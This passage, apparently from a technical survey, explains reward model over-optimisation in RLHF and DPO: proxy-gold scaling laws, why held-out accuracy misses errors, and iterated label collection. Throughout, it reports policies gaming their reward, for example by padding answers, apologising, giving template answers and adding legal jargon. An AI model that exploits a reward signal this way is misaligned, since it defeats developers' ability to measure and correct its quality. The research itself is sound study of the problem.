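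For long texts the bounds become nearly useless, because small changes to each token's probability compound. If training makes each token of a 300-token answer 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes 2.6 trillion times more likely. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier RLHF run in which the average probability ratio passed exp(25), about 72 billion, and measure an average KL divergence of 456.4 nats between two sizes of Google's Gemma model. They conclude that labels collected beforehand are unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy.

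That conclusion is reasonable, but such huge ratios are weaker evidence for it than they seem. With C at 72 billion, the bound would allow a mean squared error of 2.6 billion, although no answer in the example has a squared error above 36. The bound treats every exact wording as a separate item, whereas a reward model scores texts by features they share. If a policy starts opening its answers with a new phrase, it produces texts that the reference policy would almost never write, but the reward model may score them as accurately as before. A large ratio therefore means the bound no longer guarantees accurate scores, but whether the scores are wrong depends on what the reward model learned from its labels.

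### Where the errors come from

Sometimes people labelled too few responses of a given kind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a true reward of −2 still has a 12% chance of beating one with a true reward of 0. If 100 different kinds of equally bad response each appear in only one such comparison, about 12 will win. The loss then puts no limit on the winners' scores, because it keeps falling as the score of an undefeated response rises.

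*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) gives an example with only three options. When some pairs are rarely compared, the fitted rewards are wrong and the policy settles on an option whose true reward is zero. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that, for a range of preference-training methods, a single label on a bad option can produce a very poor policy even when the data covers the good options well.

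*Iterative Data Smoothing* overstates the case by calling this the root cause of over-optimisation. This cause can't easily explain the padded answers, for instance. The labelled data included ten of them, and answers that bad have about a 0.3% chance of winning at least five of ten comparisons. If the reward model learned a separate score for padded answers, those ten labels would almost certainly have made it negative.

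A more likely explanation is that the reward model relied on a misleading feature, such as length. Suppose thorough answers are 100 words longer than brief ones and padded answers are 400 words longer. A reward model that awards one point per extra 100 words then gives the scores in the example. Length is a good guide to quality on 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, but it fails on the responses that training makes common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a reward model learns that length predicts preference and the policy then writes needlessly long answers that score well but help the user less.

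More labels of the same kind may not fix this. Suppose a reward model can use only length and is trained on unlimited labels for the reference policy's responses. The best fit awards 0.82 points per 100 words, because pairs of brief and thorough answers far outnumber pairs that include a padded one. Padded answers now score 3.3 instead of 4. At β = 0.5 they still get a third of the probability, and true reward still falls, to −0.42.

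*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes this argument in general terms. With unlimited labels, fitting finds the reward model that does best on the reference policy's responses. Once the policy changes, a different reward model may do better on the new responses, and adding more labels on the old ones won't find it. The argument holds only if the network can't represent human preferences exactly. That is probably true, but real reward models can use far more than length, so the remaining error may be much smaller than in this crude example. The paper's remedy is importance weighting, which gives more weight to old labels on responses that resemble the current policy's output.

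Real reward models pick up such features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that summaries became too wordy when the policy was trained for overall quality and too short when it was trained for factual accuracy, and that assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

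Even if the reward model's errors have no pattern, training can favor overrated responses because it selects for high scores. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be error, even though the errors average zero across all 100. Scoring the response again doesn't help, since the reward model would give it the same score.

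*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) applies this reasoning to a method that trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of many responses to each prompt. The scores were roughly normally distributed, and with enough samples the extremes tended to be outliers. Training on these outliers could lead the policy to overfit to them.

On its own, though, this kind of selection makes progress look better than it is but doesn't reverse it. In the normal model, the other half of the winning score is real quality. The formula for π\* also raises average quality and average error by equal amounts, however low β goes. True reward falls only if high scores go with low quality among the policy's responses, as they do with padded answers.

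### Why held-out accuracy looks fine

Engineers usually check a reward model on labelled pairs of responses that they held out of training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. If those pairs come from the same source as the training data, the check can miss all of these errors. A kind of response that is scarce in the training data is just as scarce in the test. Length predicts preference in the test pairs too, so relying on it improves the result. Nobody picked the test responses for their high scores, so random errors mostly average out.

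In the example, only about two of 1,000 test pairs would include a padded answer. If the reward model got both wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that accuracy on real preference data is typically between 60% and 75%. At 70%, random variation from the choice of test pairs is about 1.4 points, so a 0.2-point drop would not be noticeable.

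Accuracy also doesn't measure how large an error is. The reward model ranks padded answers above the other two kinds whether it scores them 1.5 or 4, so its accuracy is the same. But at β = 0.5, padded answers would get 1.2% of the trained policy's probability if they scored 1.5 and 65% if they scored 4.

Eisenstein and colleagues provide the best evidence that this happens with real reward models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data. They started with five language models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining on general text, then trained each into a reward model five times with different seeds. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

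Each reward model then chose the best of 16 responses to the same prompt. On both summaries and assistant dialogue, two reward models built on different pretrained copies disagreed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements could be near-ties, but reward models built on other pretrained copies also scored the chosen responses markedly lower than the model that chose them did, and using larger models did not remove the gap. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

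When two reward models disagree, at least one must be wrong, even though both passed the same test. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because reward models trained on the same labels can rely on the same misleading feature. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every reward model in a group gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. To catch an error like that, someone has to judge the responses that the trained policy writes.

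## How over-optimisation is measured

Researchers can detect over-optimisation only if something other than the reward model used in training judges the policy's responses at many checkpoints. Using people for this is expensive, because there are many checkpoints to judge and neighbouring ones differ only slightly. To avoid that cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Other researchers were still copying their design in 2026.

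### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in for human judges is called the gold reward model. Gao and colleagues used the six-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. The rest of the experiment follows serial RLHF.

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers, writes pairs of responses to the same prompts.
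2. The gold reward model labels each pair, always choosing the response it scores higher. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these labels and kept 10% for testing.
3. They train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They freeze the proxy and optimise the policy against it.
5. As optimisation proceeds, they score the policy's responses with both reward models and plot the two averages against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

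They optimised against the proxy using PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and using best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. It samples n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

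With both methods, the proxy's average score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 responses (gold score 0.48), a muddled description of a tornado out of 100 (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34), and a sentence about potholes out of 30,000 (gold score 0.55). The gold reward model rated the pothole answer above the correct one. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between those labels and what people want.

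### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple formula if the horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling it is

gold score = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

gold score = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger β makes the curve turn down sooner. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the β term to the proxy's off-distribution failures, because purely random errors of the kind described earlier would slow the rise without reversing it.

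The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
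| Gain lost by stopping at half the peak's KL | 9% | 5% |
| Gain lost by stopping at twice the peak's KL | 17% | 8% |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The last three rows hold for any positive α and β. Both curves are fairly flat near the peak, so a developer who misses it by a factor of two in KL loses little on average.

Gao and colleagues plot their fitted coefficients but don't print the values, so the following numbers are only illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. The standard formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 4 nats at about n = 147. At n = 1,000 the gold score is still 0.95, and at n = 60,000 it is 0.66. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gold score of 0.90.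 (One caption in the paper gives the maximum best-of-n score as α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak. Its height is α²/(4β).)

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

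### Larger reward models and more labels

With the policy and the number of labels held fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so the whole improvement could be attributed to the lower β. In the illustrative reinforcement learning curve, lowering β by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises its height by 19%. This sensitivity makes the peak's position hard to predict, because a small error in either coefficient produces a large error in the predicted KL.

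More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

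### The KL penalty worked like early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with KL penalties of various strengths. A penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL distance from the reference policy, but made no measurable difference to the gold score at that distance. Stopping an unpenalised run at the distance where a penalised run settled would therefore have given about the same gold score.

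The formula for the best policy predicts the first half of this result. That policy has the highest learned reward of any policy at the same distance, so penalised training should gain more proxy score per nat. The formula does not imply that true reward will also be higher. A penalty of the right strength can still stop the policy near the peak in true reward, but choosing that strength requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

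This is one result from 2022, for a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. It is good reason to doubt that a KL penalty makes a reward model more trustworthy, but it doesn't rule out a penalty that works better than stopping early. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of KL, even without an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they couldn't explain why.

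### What later work confirmed and corrected

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the curves with open models and a different gold reward model. PPO runs showed the rise and fall, and more labels helped, as before. With best-of-n sampling, the fall was hard to see at the values of n the researchers had the compute to test, so they added 25% label noise to make it clearer. This may be because the fall is gradual. On the illustrative curve, the gold score drops by only 5% between n = 147 and n = 1,000. A developer who picks the best of a few dozen responses may never reach the peak.

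The formula used to place best-of-n sampling on the horizontal axis, log n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate the KL divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound rather than the exact value. If a prompt has only a few likely answers, extra samples soon stop changing which one is selected, so the KL divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. Some best-of-n points may therefore belong further left. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and the correction can only widen that difference.

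Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the number of labels, which the original experiment had left unsettled. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each to select from up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

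One explanation treats optimisation as picking the best item from a random sample. Choosing the best of n responses uses about log n nats of KL divergence, and if quality is normally distributed, the best of n is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. K nats can therefore raise quality by at most about √(2K) standard deviations, which accounts for the steep rise at the start of the curves. But M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about the rest. Once K passes roughly log M, the labels can't guide further optimisation, so the KL budget should grow in proportion to log M. Going from 600 labels to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times the labels justify only about twice the KL.

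The slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M when the labels contained no noise. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, so they never trained a policy. Their theory assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover labels on responses from a policy that earlier labels have already improved.

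Not every faulty reward model produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error does no harm and cites an analysis of other possible shapes, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

Newer reward models may also need their own curves. Some are language models that reason in writing before they give a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the peak gold score rises with the size of both the policy and the judge. This finding rests on 16 configurations, and the paper does not count its KL-curve fits as evidence because the processing of the KL values can't be fully traced. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reason first do better on validation tasks than judges that only answer, but that this advantage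 shrinks and often reverses once a policy is trained against them, so held-out tests can mislead developers about these judges too.

### The same curve without a reward model

By 2024 many developers had stopped fitting a separate reward model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods, which adjust the policy straight from the labels. DPO uses the formula for the best policy in its rearranged form, where the reward of a response is β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. (Here β is again the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The shared term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from another, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference policy and the labels:

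loss = −E log σ(β log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − β log(π(b)/ρ(b)))

where a is the preferred response. No separate network scores the policy's outputs, and the policy doesn't have to generate any during training.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this removes over-optimisation. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven values of β and measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

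Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak constraint often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the labels, then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's preferences surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These results therefore support the general shape of the curve but do not favour either formula.

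The DPO results are also evidence against attributing all over-optimisation to a frozen reward model scoring unfamiliar text. In DPO, the preference labels stay fixed while the policy moves away from the responses they cover, and this seems to be enough to cause over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted preferences and the policy's quality.

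### Checking the policy's own responses during training

Recent studies have measured the gap directly by judging the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions that have no single right answer. A small AI judge scored each response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and the policy trained on that score. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

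On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge is an imperfect measure of quality. A constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that a bias that changes with the policy could do so. But they also found that the policy had learned to give template-like answers that satisfied generic criteria, which makes real over-optimisation the better explanation.

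Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) found no such widening on mathematics problems. They trained a policy of 1.7 billion parameters with a judge of about 26 billion. The judge read each problem and response, and the probability it gave that the final answer was correct served as the reward. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the judge. A program also checked every training response against the answer key, but in this run those results did not affect training.

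Over 100 steps, this produced 25,600 responses, each with a reward and a known correct answer. The average reward stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the policy's actual accuracy, so the judge's scores were slightly too low on average and didn't become inflated as the policy changed. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key.

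A second run used only problems that the original policy mostly failed. The judge became overconfident, with an average probability of 0.28 when true accuracy was 0.17, although the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10% over 50 steps. The choice of problems probably caused the overconfidence, since Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the judge on answers of mixed difficulty. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that many reward models get worse when the difficulty of the questions shifts. A reward model can therefore be off-distribution because of the prompts, even before the policy changes.

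This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one random seed, one subject and a policy far smaller than its judge, and the company that built the judge ran the study. The runs were also short. The medical policy's quality was still rising at step 100 too, although steps in the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

Mathematics is probably an easier case. A judge that can solve the problem itself can compare the policy's final answer with its own, and confident writing doesn't change whether the two match. For an open-ended medical answer, the judge has to weigh many qualities, and one biased toward bulleted summaries may reward them whatever they contain. The researchers could also easily check every mathematics response against the answer key. For medical advice, they would have to hire people or use a stronger judge, which can itself be wrong.

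An answer key used only for evaluation doesn't stop a policy from over-optimising the proxy reward it trains on. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its answers got worse. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right. The answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

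### What a developer can see without new labels

An ordinary serial run has no gold reward model and usually no answer key. The developer sees the reward model's score, which keeps rising after quality has peaked. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward model's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

To find that point, somebody has to judge current responses. Suppose labellers compare the latest policy's answers with those of an earlier checkpoint. If they prefer the latest policy only 45% of the time, about 400 comparisons would put that result two standard errors below an even split. At 48%, it would take about 2,500. The curve is flat near the peak, so a developer probably won't notice the decline until some way past it. Using a stronger AI judge is cheaper than hiring people, but the one Yang and colleagues used cost 20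 times as much as their training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks.

Even a gold score can miss problems if it measures only the average. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies, overall task success rose while one kind of failure became more common.

KL divergence is the obvious thing to watch in the meantime because it needs no labels. Disagreement between several reward models is another warning sign that needs none. For a fixed method and reward model, KL is a reasonable guide. The two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at nearly the same KL, so a developer who has located the peak once can probably reuse it for a similar run. But in their runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, was therefore roughly proportional to steps, so in a similar set-up watching KL adds little to counting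 updates.

KL distance fails as a guide to over-optimisation when the optimisation method or the reward model changes. PPO and best-of-n sampling reach their peak gold scores at very different KL distances, and a better reward model moves the peak to a larger distance. The two methods look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, but even then PPO reaches a higher peak.

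KL also rises with harmless changes in phrasing, while a small, targeted change can do serious damage. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, though the logged KL never reached 0.01. With so few questions, the size of the drop is uncertain. Training programs also often log KL per token. If this one did, the total for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, which is still small compared with the PPO runs. A high KL is a good reason to collect labels on current responses, but a low KL is weak evidence that the policy is still improving.

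## Collecting fresh labels in rounds

Labels on the current policy's responses can show a developer that quality has started to fall. The developer can also use them to fit a new reward model to the kind of responses the policy now produces, which can help reverse the decline. Iterated RLHF does this repeatedly. Experiments so far suggest that it works, though not completely, and that the results depend a good deal on what the developer carries over from one round to the next.

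### The procedure and its three choices

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a version general enough to cover most projects. At the start of round 1, the latest policy is the reference policy. Each round has seven steps.

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Labellers choose the better response in each pair.
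3. Engineers decide whether to train on the new labels alone or to combine them with labels from earlier rounds.
4. They train a new reward model on the chosen labels, starting from the same initial network in every round.
5. They decide whether to use the new reward model alone or to combine it with the earlier ones.
6. They choose the policy's starting weights, which can be the reference policy's, the latest policy's or a mixture.
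7. Reinforcement learning trains the policy from that starting point, and the result becomes the latest policy.

Round 1 is the same as serial RLHF because there is nothing to combine yet. From round 2 onwards, the developer has a choice to make in steps 3, 5 and 6. Only the latest policy writes new responses, because the developer already has labels on the earlier policies' responses.

### The small example in a second round

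In the example with brief, thorough and padded answers, training at β = 0.5 produced a policy that padded 65% of its answers, because the reward model scored padded answers 4 when they deserved −2. In the first round, labellers compared 5,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy. Suppose they now compare 5,000 pairs from the trained policy.

| Expected number | First round | Second round |
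|---|---|---|
| Padded answers among the 10,000 responses | 10 | 6,463 |
| Comparisons of a padded and a brief answer | 9 | 1,261 |
| Comparisons of a padded and a thorough answer | 1 | 1,025 |
| Comparisons of a brief and a thorough answer | 891 | 309 |

Labellers prefer the brief answer to the padded one 88% of the time. The old reward model predicts they will prefer the padded one 98% of the time, so its average loss on these comparisons is about 3.5, when a correct score would give 0.37. Refitting therefore lowers the score for padded answers to about −2, with a standard error of less than 0.1 given this many comparisons. Nearly half of the new comparisons are between two answers of the same kind, so they give no information about how the kinds should rank.

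Retraining from the reference policy with the corrected scores gives 55% brief answers, 45% thorough ones and almost no padding. The average true reward is 0.45, compared with −1.13 after the first round and 0.097 before any training.

The developer could instead carry on from the padded policy. If the KL penalty is now measured from that policy too, the formula for the best policy applies twice:

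π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r₂(y)/β) ∝ ρ(y) exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rounds' reward models. The second policy is optimised against their sum, so the first model's mistakes still affect it. A padded answer gets 4 − 2 = 2 and a thorough answer gets 1 + 1 = 2, so the two rounds together boost both by the same factor. The policy ends up with 85% thorough answers and a true reward of 0.83, because it could move away from its starting point twice. But 0.9% of its answers are padded, nine times the reference policy's share, even though the current reward model scores them correctly. If the penalty had stayed tied to the reference policy, r₁ would drop out of the formula and the starting point would affect only how long training takes.

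The example also gives a reason to keep old labels. After retraining from the reference policy, only about one answer in 89,000 is padded, so 10,000 fresh responses in a third round would probably include none. A reward model fitted only to labels on those responses would then have no evidence against padding. If it treated length as a sign of quality, it would score padded answers 4 again, and the next policy would produce them again. Pooling old and new labels avoids this because it keeps the roughly 2,300 second-round comparisons that involve padded answers.

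Wolf and colleagues connect this kind of cycle to research on predictions that change the thing they predict. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it on that policy's responses produces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the policy writes. PPO doesn't generally meet that condition. In the example, raising the score of padded responses by a few points can make them go from rare to most of the policy's output.

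All of this assumes that the reward model can tell a thorough answer from a padded one, which it can't do if it can use only length. The best fit to both rounds of labels would then subtract about half a point for every extra 100 words, which gives padded answers the right score but thorough ones −0.5 instead of 1. The fresh labels would have replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones, and retraining from the reference policy would give a true reward of 0.04, worse than no training at all.

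### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

The best-documented early use of rounds on a large chat assistant is Anthropic's, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked with 52-billion-parameter models and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies.

Bai and colleagues turned to collecting labels in rounds because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They checked calibration, which is whether a one-point lead in score, for example, corresponds to labellers choosing that response 73% of the time. A reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated on held-out comparisons. But when they kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, accuracy fell, and it kept falling as they raised the threshold.

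They offer three explanations for the drop: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which makes any pair hard to rank. Fresh labels directly address only the shortage of data, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish its effect from those of the other two.

A second test gives clearer evidence that training was exploiting the reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, trained a policy against one and scored its responses with both. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores. The gap probably understates the problem, since both reward models can make the same mistakes.

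The remedy was simple. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. (They call it "iterated online" training, and note that this isn't the usual meaning of "online".) By the end they had three sets of helpfulness comparisons:

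- 44,000 on responses from the initial model
- 52,000 mostly on responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16
- 22,000 on responses from the succession of RLHF policies

The later sets contained many more high-scoring responses, as intended, but they were also harder to judge. The final reward model, trained on all three sets, predicted held-out choices with 74% accuracy on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Fresh labels cover the responses on which the reward model most needs data, but each may carry less information than an older label, because a labeller's choice between two good answers is closer to random.

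Bai and colleagues compared policies using Elo scores, the rating system from chess. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and picked a reply at each turn, and the researchers converted the win rates into ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, and one point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The policies trained with weekly updates clearly beat those trained only on the first two sets.

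That comparison wasn't a fair test of the updates, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, because the updated models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. PPO made more passes over each sample, and the reward model's context window was 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024.

A controlled experiment compared two policies trained with the same settings but different reward models. One reward model was fitted to the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other to an equal number drawn from the three sets, about 15,000 from each. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

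This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on the initial model's responses. It is weaker evidence for collecting labels in rounds. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies. Another third came from picking the best of several samples, which needs an early reward model but no policy training. Most of the gain could have come from either third. The comparison also used only one run per side. Finally, Bai and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the crowdworkers may have improved over the project, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which model wrote the responses.

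Even with weekly updates, the reward model's scores implied much larger Elo gains than crowdworkers found when they rated snapshots of the final policy. A large part of the gap came from the prompts. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, but in the test it took part in the whole conversation, so the prompts looked different. Other causes included real errors in the reward model.

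Harmlessness had a separate problem that more rounds of the same kind wouldn't have solved. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimising harmlessness while under-optimising helpfulness. Crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful behaviour were told to choose the more harmful reply, so that they could explore how far the model would go. The conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. New labels collected under that instruction would have had the same gap, and the weekly updates included no harmlessness labels anyway. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

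### Llama 2 and what developers disclose

Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, went through five versions, with human labels arriving in weekly batches. Meta's researchers worried that a reward model's accuracy would drop quickly on responses from a new version of the policy, so they gathered labels on the latest version's responses before training the next. Their reason was close to Anthropic's, but they put more stress on the policy's changing output than on the shortage of good responses.

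In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe Llama 2's policy training as a mixture of PPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and then trains on the ones the reward model scores highest. They cite both Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude as demonstrations that training in rounds improves a model significantly, but add that outsiders don't have full access to the data, models and training details. Other researchers therefore can't rerun either project without the rounds.

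It is harder to say how common rounds are now. Wolf and colleagues write in 2025 that industry has widely adopted them, citing Ziegler and colleagues' study, the InstructGPT paper and the Anthropic paper. These appeared between 2019 and 2022, and only the Anthropic paper describes a sustained run of rounds. The three papers show that leading developers knew about the method and that some used it. They don't show how many rounds a developer runs in 2025 or 2026, what share of the labels covers the latest policy, or how often people rather than AI models supply the labels.

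### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Anthropic compared whole training runs, so its results can't show which parts of the procedure matter. Wolf and colleagues varied the three choices separately, using a gold reward model in place of people.

Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models fitted in each round had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each round they collected simulated labels on responses to 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps they scored its responses to 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran four rounds for each combination of choices, with eight random seeds for every combination except the one that restarted from the reference policy and used only the newest labels and reward model, which had four. The scale is small because one seed of one combination took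 about 35 hours on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for gold scoring.

The KL penalty was almost absent, with a coefficient of 0.0001, so a policy that had moved 200 nats lost only 0.02 points. This let the policies train far past their peaks, which is useful for studying over-optimisation, but a careful developer would not let them go that far.

Wolf and colleagues report the gold scores only as curves. Beyond about 200 nats, policies from round 1 fell to negative gold scores. By round 4, every method of choosing labels kept the gold score positive at large distances, as long as the policy restarted from the reference policy each time.

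They compared three ways to choose which labels to keep: pooling all the labels so far, using only the newest, and sampling from every round to keep the total constant. Pooling did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in round 2. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest labels. Ensuring that each prompt appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

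Pooling combines two advantages. By round 4, the pooled reward model has four times as many labels as the first one, and they come from a wider range of policies. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that 1,000 labels is a weak starting point, so simply adding more might have helped a lot. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed to fit a reward model to four times as many labels from the reference policy alone, which it did not do.

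The arm that used only the newest labels is therefore the most informative about freshness, even though it wasn't the best. Its round 4 reward model had no more labels than its round 1 model. The labels differed only in which policy wrote the responses, and that was enough to prevent the collapse at high KL. The experiment used only four seeds and one small model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the direction agrees with Anthropic's controlled experiment.

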